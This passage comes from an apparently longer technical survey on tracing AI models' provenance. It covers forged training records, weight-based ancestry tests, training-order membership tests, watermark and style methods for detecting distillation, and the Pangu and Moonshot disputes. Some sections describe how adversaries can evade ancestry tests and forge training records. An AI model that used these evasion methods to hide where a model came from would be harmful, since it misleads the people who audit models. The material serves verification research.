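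These results support Suliman and colleagues' view that a well-informed verifier can detect current forgeries. But the right tolerance depends on the developer's hardware. A verifier who allows only 10⁻⁸, the usual error on their own GPU, may reject an honest record from another type of GPU. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ makes this less likely, but it also admits errors about as large as those of Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries. Saving checkpoints less often also increases the error in honest records, which makes a single forged step harder to detect.

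Better control of the arithmetic can reduce the honest error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports exact replication of training across three types of GPU, including training of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. A verifier could then set the tolerance to zero, and a forger would need to find valid data that produces an exact match.

Without such control, large language models are probably a harder case than the classifiers in these experiments. Developers often train them in 16-bit formats and with very large batches, so one document changes an update only slightly, and honest replays may differ by more than that. Suliman and colleagues measured replay error for only one language model, which had about 658,000 weights.

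## Whether weights show that one model descends from another

Tests of ancestry are among the most reliable ways to learn about a model's history from its weights. A developer may be able to show that other data could have produced nearly the same training steps, but a close match with someone else's weights is much harder to explain away. These tests are also useful because documentation is poor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, came with no information about their parent. The site also doesn't check what developers enter, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

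### Why ancestry is easier to test than data

Fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only a short distance, whereas two models trained from different random seeds end up far apart even if they use the same data. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from seven families using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.906 between models and their relatives, such as fine-tuned or merged versions, and 0.034 between unrelated models.

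Nearly every weight contributes to the resemblance between a model and its ancestor, so the evidence of descent is much stronger than the faint effect of a single training document. An examiner also has billions of weights to compare when determining ancestry, which takes only a few bits to state.

### An exact test of independence

To decide whether a resemblance is surprising, an examiner needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look. Retraining a large model many times to find out would be too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues use shuffled copies of one model for comparison.

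This works under two conditions. The random start must not favour any hidden unit over another, which is true of the standard methods. The training rule must also treat all units alike, so that shuffling and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling:

A(π(θ₀)) = π(A(θ₀))

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, A is the whole training process and π is a shuffle. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam meet this condition, but a rule that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not.

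A shuffled copy of the final model is therefore exactly what the same training would have produced from another, equally likely start. With T shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If four of 99 shuffled copies resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. The smallest p-value 99 shuffles can give is 0.01.

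The p-value is valid whatever data the developers used and however the second model was made, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival. Shuffling also corrects a flaw in raw distances. Earlier researchers had found that these distances are sometimes larger between related models than between unrelated ones. A shuffled copy contains the same numbers as the original, so differences in the overall size of the weights affect both equally.

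### Reaching much smaller p-values

A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. For each layer, it finds the one-to-one pairing of the two models' hidden units that makes the paired units as similar as possible overall. If the models are unrelated, this pairing is just a random shuffle. If one descends from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to this:

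r = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the two units in pair i.

Suppose a layer has four units, and units 1 to 4 of one model pair with units 1, 2, 4 and 3 of the other. The squared differences between the paired unit numbers add up to 2, so the correlation r is 0.8. Four of the 24 possible pairings give a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 1/6. In Llama 2 7B, which has 11,008 units per layer, a correlation of only 0.1 would have a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. Because an examiner can shuffle each layer separately, the layers give independent p-values, which a standard formula combines into one.

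Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and the tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. When Llama 2 was compared with four of its descendants, the faster test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. For four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88.

One of the descendants was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The tests still clearly linked the two. They also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

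Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the predictions of two independently trained models did.

### When someone has rearranged the model

The exact test doesn't work if someone shuffles the units after fine-tuning, and it requires both models to have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models whose units or architecture may have changed.

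Many language models use gated layers, in which each hidden unit calculates two values from its input, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the two. Each value has its own set of incoming weights. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that reordering the units in one set generally requires reordering the other in the same way to keep the model's outputs unchanged. Their test therefore pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other twice, once using each value, and checks whether the pairings agree.

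Suppose someone copies a model and moves unit 1 to position 3. Both pairings will match the original's unit 1 with the copy's unit 3, so they still agree. For unrelated models, there is no reason for the two pairings to resemble each other.

This second test doesn't guarantee exact p-values. But across 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, while every related pair scored close to zero. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models from different seeds on the same data and compared them at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The results ranged from 0.027 to 0.81, so a threshold of 0.01 would never have wrongly flagged the two models as related.

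To imitate a determined copier, researchers replaced each of the 32 gated layers in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, in turn with a new layer twice as wide, trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still detected the connection every time. This makes evasion harder, but a match in one layer doesn't prove that someone copied that layer's weights, because the replacement layers matched without any copied weights.

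The test can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta had said it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, or removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers Meta had probably kept for the 3-billion-weight model. In the first of these layers, the 8,192 remaining units seem to come from throughout the original 14,336, not just from the beginning.

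Neither test can show which of two related models is the parent, or whether they are siblings instead. Two models that both descend from a third are not independent, even if neither developer ever saw the other's model.

### Finding the parent

Horwitz and colleagues tried to recover whole family trees of models, including the direction of descent. In a tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps separating them, so the closest models are probably parent and child.

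Distance is the same in both directions, so the researchers needed something else to tell the parent from the child. They used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − mean)⁴ / (average of (w − mean)²)²

The weights (−2, 0, 0, 2) have a kurtosis of 2, while (−1, −1, 1, 1) have a kurtosis of 1. In the models the researchers studied, kurtosis rose almost steadily during general pre-training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. They suggest that broad data requires more varied weights. If both models in a pair were fine-tuned, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

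Their algorithm adds a penalty to the distance between two models when the kurtosis indicates that the proposed parent is the child. It then joins all the models into a tree by choosing the parent-child links with the lowest total distance, including penalties. They tested it mainly on image models, in groups of 105 that formed five trees. They counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right.

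| Models | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, corrections of varying complexity | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, corrections of equal complexity | 96% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 94% |
| One tree of 121 models, five levels deep | 79% |

The method recovered all but one of the links among five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It treated version 1.4 as a child of 1.3, but the two were siblings. The researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule for these models because each new version came from further general training. An examiner who misjudged the kind of training would get the direction of descent wrong, so kurtosis is fairly weak evidence in a dispute about who copied whom. Dated releases or a timestamped commitment to the weights would be more convincing.

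The algorithm also assumes that each model has one parent, but developers often merge several models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can identify the parents of such a mixture. It downloads only a sample of each model's weights, taken from the same positions in every model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the sample is about 100 to 300 MB, while the full model is 15 GB. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.6 in the other and 0.48 in the merged model. If the merged model is a weighted average of the two, the shares must be 30% and 70%, because 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The other sampled weights should give the same shares. The tool attaches a probability to each verdict and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

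### A signature that ignores rearrangement

Searching for the best pairing of units takes time. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the search by comparing a quantity that reordering doesn't change. In the networks they study, each block adds a correction to its input, and two weight matrices, W_in and W_out, help to calculate that correction. Their product is

M = W_out·W_in

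Reordering the hidden units multiplies W_in by P and W_out by P⁻¹, which cancel in M. Rescaling the units cancels in the same way.

However, training gives M a similar feature in many unrelated models, namely unusually large entries on its diagonal, most often with a negative sum. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal entry from each entry on the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I

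Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the number of rows, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. R is the centred residual signature. The ancestry score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching blocks.

Suppose two unrelated models have the matrices

M₁ = [−2, 1; 0, −2] and M₂ = [−2, 0; 1, −2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, which might suggest a common ancestor. Subtracting −2 from the diagonal entries leaves [0, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 0], whose similarity is zero.

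The effect is much smaller in real models. Among independently trained GPT-2-style models, the subtraction reduced the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015. Both figures are far below the scores of related models, so the subtraction widened a gap that already existed.

The researchers tested the score on very small networks and on language models with 30 million weights. It had an AUC of 1.0 in both groups. Among the language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, for one with 70% of its weights pruned. Independent models scored at most 0.004, and so did distilled models, which learned from another model's outputs but started from new random weights.

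Simpler measures also had an AUC of 1.0 on these models until the researchers disguised the descendants. The next table gives the AUC on the small networks. Frobenius distance measures how far apart two models' weights are, and singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

| Measure | Unchanged | Units reordered | Units strongly rescaled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
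| Centred residual signature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Frobenius distance | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance between singular values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An AUC of 0 means the measure ranked every unrelated pair as more similar than every related one. A method that first searches for the best alignment of the units also scored 1.0 throughout, but took 76 times as long on the language models.

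The researchers also compared Llama 2 with ten public models. Two lightly fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, and Code Llama scored 0.336 after much more training. Seven unrelated models scored at most 0.0004. Despite this gap, seven comparison models can't support a p-value below 1/8. Zhu and colleagues' exact test avoids this limit because shuffling provides as many comparisons as the examiner wants.

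### Spectra and activations

Some methods examine only the singular values of the weight matrices, known as their spectrum. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) takes this approach for part of its analysis and reports that spectra separate model families, while the directions of the weights reveal finer differences between models with the same base.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce one matrix in each layer to a single number that measures how evenly the matrix's strength is spread across directions. They average these numbers within each of eight groups of layers and compare two models by the squared correlation between their eight averages. On 120 pairs of models, the method had an AUC of 0.987. With a threshold of 0.9, it identified 90% of related pairs but also flagged 4 of 90 unrelated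 ones. At that rate, screening 10,000 unrelated models would produce more than 400 false positives.

Other methods give both models the same text and compare their activations. These methods don't require the weights to line up, but models that learn from similar text tend to develop similar activations. Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates, using a threshold of 0.5 taken from earlier work. The table includes their own method, which compares how activations change from layer to layer.

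| Method | Average for unrelated pairs | Related pairs caught | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.034 | 92% | 0% |
| REEF (activations) | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |
| CREF (activations) | 0.692 | 100% | 98% |
| AttnDiff (attention patterns) | 0.751 | 100% | 71% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 0.248 | 100% | 0% |

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't fully solve the problem. With REEF, even after a correction for statistical bias, one Qwen model resembled an unrelated member of the Qwen series more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version. The bias can be large. Two sets of random activations, with 200 texts and 8,192 values per text, had a similarity of 0.976 before the correction and 0.001 after it.

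### What an informed adversary can change

Someone who knows about these tests can rearrange or rescale a model's weights without affecting its outputs, alter its architecture, train it further, or adjust the weights to lower its score on a particular test. Rearranging the weights takes almost no computation and defeats direct comparisons of weights, but not the tests designed to withstand it. Further training and targeted changes can weaken any of the signatures, but they usually require some computation or reduce the model's quality.

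In one experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered a descendant's score to the level of unrelated models, which reduced its performance by 1.5%. Keeping the score reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. He et al. used targeted changes to lower a model's score on their similarity measure to 0.65, which raised its perplexity by 12%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the score.

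These results cover only the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack might hide a model's origin more easily. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is original, especially if its developer knew which test the examiner would use. A strong positive result is much more informative, because none of these attacks would accidentally make an independently trained model look like a copy.

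### Ancestry without the suspect's weights

A company that offers a model only through an online service can keep its weights secret. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the owner of an original model can test whether such a model descends from it, using the order of the original training data. The test relies on the tendency of models to retain recent examples best, which a fine-tuned model inherits from its parent.

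1. Draw a random sample of training texts and note when the original model trained on each.
2. Find the probability that the suspect model gives each text.
3. Divide by the probability from an unrelated reference model, to correct for texts that are easy to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the training order.

If xᵢ is a text, tᵢ its place in the training order, μ the suspect and μ₀ the reference model, the test statistic is

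ρ = rank correlation of log(μ(xᵢ)/μ₀(xᵢ)) with tᵢ

The p-value is exact if the owner shuffled the data at random before training, because a model with no connection to the training run can't depend on the shuffled order, even if its developer used the same texts. Ordinary membership inference on a published work doesn't guarantee an exact p-value.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1. By chance, the correlation for n texts varies by about 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.01 therefore can't be reliably detected with 10,000 texts, because chance variation is just as large. With a million texts, it is ten times the chance variation, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

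Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting the original training texts. For one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

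The method also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. Its developers said they had trained it on a version of the data without duplicates, but its predictions matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The test can therefore check developers' claims about training data as well as ancestry, provided the examiner has the order of each candidate data set.

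That requirement is the main obstacle for outsiders, since developers rarely publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. The examiner would also need proof that the order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect model first, sort the texts by the probabilities it assigns them, and present the result as the training order. A commitment to the order, made before the suspect model existed, would prevent this.

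Many services don't reveal the probability a model assigns to a given text, but the researchers could estimate it from the model's predictions and still got low p-values. The task is much harder if the owner has only text generated by the suspect model. Counting the phrases this text shares with different parts of the training data required at least several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the suspect model's text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but the method lost its power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

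### The Pangu dispute

In 2025, a person or group using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub accusing Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the analysis was anonymous and later disappeared from GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) is a version with named authors.

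Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while Qwen 2.5 14B is a dense model, which uses all of them. Developers can convert a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and continue training it, a process called upcycling. Yoon and colleagues argue that Huawei made Pangu by upcycling Qwen 2.5 14B.

Their statistic uses the four weight matrices in each attention layer. They calculate the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which gives four lists with one number per layer. They then correlate the two models' corresponding lists, stretching the shorter lists if the models have different numbers of layers. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The lists also stayed similar in a Qwen model that Alibaba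 was known to have upcycled.

Huawei denied the accusation, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model, The Decoder reports. A 5 July statement, quoted in Zhang's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025), acknowledged that some basic components used open-source code from other language models, with the required copyright notices. Shared code might lead to similar settings, but it wouldn't by itself give two models the same weights.

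The statistic is much weaker evidence than the tests described above. A standard deviation doesn't depend on where each weight is in the matrix, so it misses similarities in arrangement, which are so hard to explain by chance without a common origin. Two matrices with no weights in common can have the same standard deviation. The pattern across layers may also reflect similar architectures or training settings, and Yoon and colleagues say that it captures architectural characteristics.

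The comparison group is also small, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so 0.927 isn't far outside the observed range. He and colleagues' spectral method, which also compares profiles across layers, gives further reason for caution. Four unrelated pairs passed its threshold of 0.9 for the squared correlation, which means their correlations were about 0.95 or more. The method's profiles contain only eight numbers and describe a different property of the weights, so its false-positive rate doesn't carry over to the Pangu analysis. But these pairs show that layer profiles can correlate highly without common ancestry.

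The correlation justifies a closer look but doesn't show that Huawei copied Qwen. Both companies have released their weights, so an examiner could compare individual units and layers, for example with Zhu and colleagues' second test.

### The Composer case

The main evidence in a March 2026 dispute was much simpler. A leaked identifier linked Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. An identifier like this can reveal a model's parent without statistical analysis, but only if the developer makes the mistake of exposing it. Developers can rename a model far more easily than they can remove its parent's traces from the weights.

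Without the leak, outsiders would have needed access to Composer's weights to compare them with Kimi's. Moonshot would know the order of its own training data, so it could have tried the training-order test through Cursor's service. But it would have had to disclose at least part of that order to convince anyone else.

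## Whether training on another model's outputs can be detected

Ancestry tests can't detect distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher), because the student receives none of the teacher's weights. If the student started from an existing model, an ancestry test will point to that model instead. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own model R1. A comparison of weights would correctly trace the student to Qwen but would not detect the training on R1's answers.

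Evidence of distillation has to come from what the student model learned. The owner of the teacher model can hide a mark in the teacher's outputs for students to learn. Without such a mark, an examiner can only look for unusual similarities in how the two models behave.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A text watermark is a hidden statistical bias in a model's choice of words. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a method called Gumbel-max. For each possible next token, a program calculates a number R between 0 and 1 from a secret key, the token itself and the three tokens before it. R looks random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same value. If p is the probability the model gives a token, the program picks the token with the highest value of

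R^(1/p)

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and their R values are 0.5 and 0.7. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the program writes "large". After other words the R values would differ, and "big" might win. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. But the winning tokens tend to have high R values, and anyone with the key can check this by calculating

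S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

over all the tokens in a text. In text written without the key, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each term averages 1. A text of T tokens then scores about T, with a standard deviation of √T. The exact distribution is known (a gamma distribution), so the score gives a p-value. For 100 tokens, a score of 130 or more has a p-value of about 0.3%.

The watermark is strongest where the next token is uncertain. The average term rises from 1 to 1.5 when two tokens are equally likely, but stays at 1 when the next token is certain, because there is no choice to bias. TextSeal therefore gives more weight to uncertain tokens. It also switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. Readers don't seem to notice the watermark. Of 6,000 comparisons between answers with and without it, 79% were ties, and the watermarked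 answer won 50.9% of the rest.

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of this bias, so after certain sequences of three tokens it is slightly more likely to predict the token that the key favours. To measure this, Sander and colleagues had a model with 14 billion weights write solutions to 5,000 maths problems. They kept 2,352 that were correct and well formed, and fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on them. They then fed the solutions to the student, recorded which token it considered most likely at each position, and scored those predictions with the key.

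The solutions themselves contain many tokens with high R values, so a model that had never trained on them could score well just by repeating phrases from earlier in the same solution. To prevent this, the researchers scored each three-token sequence only the first time it appeared in a solution, and counted identical predictions after identical sequences only once.

This left between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each watermark tested. With two million, the standard deviation of the average term is only about 0.0007, so an average of 1.01 would be 14 standard deviations above the expected value. The p-value for TextSeal was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without the extra weight on uncertain tokens. Two other watermarks also carried over to students. The watermark didn't make the solutions less useful for training. The student's score on a test of school maths rose from 64.5% to 79.9%,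 while a student trained on solutions without a watermark reached 75.5%.

An inherited watermark is very strong evidence that a model was trained on the teacher's outputs. As with strings planted at random in a web page, the p-value depends on a secret that can't have influenced an unconnected model. However, the teacher's owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the outputs. Conditions in the experiment were also favourable, because the student's fine-tuning data contained only watermarked solutions, the researchers had those exact solutions, and they tested the student straight after fine-tuning. An owner who keeps logs would have the answers sent to suspicious accounts, but a real student would probably also be trained on a lot of other data.

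### Comparing a student with possible teachers

In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher without relying on a watermark. They assumed the examiner had the student's weights and could query each candidate teacher, but had neither the teachers' weights nor any training data.

For image classifiers, the researchers first train a generator to produce images that the student classifies confidently. The images must also reproduce the averages and variances stored in the student's batch normalisation layers. These statistics summarise the student's training data, so matching them helps make the images realistic. The researchers then run the images through the student and each candidate teacher, and measure how much the candidate's predicted probabilities differ from the student's. Each image scores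 1 divided by this difference, and they name the candidate with the highest average score as the teacher.

Dividing by the difference gives near-perfect matches a lot of weight. Suppose candidate A's predictions differ from the student's by 0.01 on one image and 1 on another, while candidate B's differ by 0.2 on both. A's average score is 50.5 and B's is 5, so the method picks A even though B is closer on average.

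For text-to-image models, the researchers gave the student and teacher an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then compared the resulting images. The table shows the results with 100 inputs.

| Type of model | Students tested | Candidate teachers | Correct teacher named | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 48 | 4 | 87% | 25% |
| Classifiers of larger photographs (ImageNet) | 27 | 3 | 75% | 33% |
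| Text-to-image generators | 10 | 3 | 100% | 33% |

With 100 real training images instead of generated ones, accuracy on the two sets of classifiers would have been 95% and 91%. The method also needs the teacher to have had a strong influence. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the student minimised

(1 − λ) × error on the true labels + λ × difference from the teacher

When λ was below 0.5, the student's predictions could be as far from its teacher's as from those of an independently trained model, and the method failed.

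The figures in the table come from a multiple-choice test, which always selects one of the candidates, even if the student had a different teacher or none at all. An accusation requires a yes-or-no answer, so Shi and colleagues also ran a yes-or-no test on 30 pairs of image generators, of which 10 were real teacher-student pairs. With 50 images per model, the test was right 86% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have been right 67% of the time.

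With 100 images, accuracy fell to 80%. This may be because the null hypothesis was that the two models' images are statistically independent. That can be false for models that learned from similar pictures, and more images then make it easier to detect a resemblance not caused by distillation. The researchers leave language models to future work.

### Recognising a teacher's style

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for language models that looks for a teacher's grammatical patterns in the student's writing. It needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers.

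1. Give the student and all the candidates the same prompts.
2. Replace each word in the responses with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and count the sequences of three to five.
3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and drop the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance δ between each of the student's responses and each profile.
5. Compare these distances with the distances between the candidates themselves.

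The last step is needed because some models write in a style that is close to everyone's. For a candidate T, let μ be the average distance of the other candidates' responses from T's profile on the same prompt, and σ the overall spread of those distances. The student's score is

Z = average of (δ − μ) / σ

and the lowest score indicates the most likely teacher. Suppose the student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.32 from candidate B. Other candidates are typically 0.31 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.40 from B, with a spread of 0.04. The scores are then −0.2 for A and −2 for B. B is the likelier teacher, although A is slightly closer. SCOUT names a teacher only if the gap between the two lowest scores exceeds a threshold, and otherwise gives no verdict.

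The researchers tested SCOUT on two public models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and on twelve descendants that other groups had trained further. On each of four sets of prompts, two mathematical and two conversational, it traced all fourteen to R1 and correctly classified the two original Qwen models as not derived from it. Another method, DistillDetect, compares the student with a checkpoint from before distillation. It matched SCOUT on the mathematical sets, but it identified none of the twelve descendants on one conversational set and four on the other. When the researchers instead gave it a checkpoint from after distillation, a mistake an outsider might make, it identified at most three.

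These results show that a teacher's style can persist through further training, including reinforcement learning. But all twelve descendants came from one teacher through two parents, and R1 was always among the candidates. In practice, an examiner's candidates may not include the true teacher.

Jang and colleagues tested that situation only on newly distilled students. They trained 19 students on maths and 19 on conversation, then ran each method with the true teacher among four candidates and again with it removed. When the teacher was removed, a method was correct only if it gave no verdict.

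| Method | Maths: teacher found | Maths: wrong teacher accepted | Conversation: teacher found | Conversation: wrong teacher accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 to 10 | 13 | 5 to 12 |
| Classifier of grammatical patterns | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral model as judge | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Solar model as judge | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

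The ranges for DistillDetect depend on which students the researchers used to set its threshold. It made more mistakes when none of those students had been trained on the outputs of the teacher in question. When SCOUT's threshold was set under the same condition, its correct decisions on maths fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76, although it still accepted no wrong teacher.

No false accusations among 19 students is a good result, but the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 15%. SCOUT's accuracy also drops sharply when the candidates include close relatives, such as successive versions of one model. Failing to find a teacher doesn't clear the developer. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can make the original source unrecoverable, and they have not yet tested students whose developers deliberately tried to hide the source.

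### Similarity without deliberate copying

Even a correct match doesn't show how the teacher's outputs reached the student. People post chatbot answers on websites, in code repositories and in public data sets, which developers collect as training data. A developer can therefore train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model or knowing where the text came from. A model may also pick up some of GPT-4o's traits indirectly, if it is trained on answers from an open model that was itself trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

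Comparing the student with other models trained on recent web text would help, because they would share any resemblance to the teacher that comes from the web in general. But developers collect different parts of the web, so some differences between the models would remain. Watermarks have the same problem, since watermarked answers can also end up online. A provider could use a different watermark key for each customer to show which customer's answers the student had learned from, but that customer might have published or resold them.

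Logs from the teacher model's service are better evidence of intent, because they can show who sent the queries, how many they sent, and whether they tried to hide their identity. But they can't show what someone did with the answers.

### The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek

Several accusations in 2026 relied on evidence of this kind. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to the companies using internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

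In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a more specific claim about Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026), he wrote in a post that the US government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The post described an internal Moonshot platform for switching between ways of accessing US models, but included no data that others could check.

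Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that AI experts called the US accusations "political" and "reckless" and said they lacked justification. Some also argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs, which is a separate question from whether Moonshot used them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

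Anthropic had actually launched Fable on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still a short time to train a large model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one can take much less. Sander and colleagues' student model improved considerably after training on just 2,352 solutions. The launch date is also irrelevant to whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Most of these requests went to Claude Opus, not Fable. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of similar conduct.

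*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't respond to an inquiry sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had rejected earlier US claims about distillation as groundless. Reports followed in October that both companies had also used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), these reports relied largely on anonymous sources and statements from US providers, and no public technical evidence confirmed them.

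Anthropic's evidence is fairly detailed, but it comes from account and traffic logs rather than tests of the accused companies' models. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Even if the logs are accurate, they don't show how much Claude's answers contributed to any released model, and not all of them point to direct copying from Claude's own service. Anthropic also reports that some labs buy saved conversations from resellers, so a lab's own queries may account for only part of what it trained on.

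If Kimi's online service sometimes returned Claude's answers, as alleged, a close match between responses could mean that the examiner was comparing Claude with itself. An examiner should therefore run a downloaded copy of K3, which cannot forward requests to Claude. Even then, SCOUT might struggle to tell Fable from versions of Opus, so a match with Claude in general would be much easier to defend than the White House's claim about Fable.

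## Whether training records can be forged

A developer accused of distillation could answer with a training record that lists all the data it used, but the record proves little if such records are easy to fake. In the forgeries described earlier, the developer kept the real checkpoints and changed only the data. A thief who has just the final weights has to invent the checkpoints too. Jia and colleagues, who designed proof-of-learning, expected this to take at least as much computation as honest training, but another team found a way to do it with less in the same year.

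Successful forgeries would also undermine claims about training data. Suliman and colleagues point out that if two different records for the same model were both accepted, they would imply that the developer both did and didn't train on any example found in only one of them.

### Invented checkpoints

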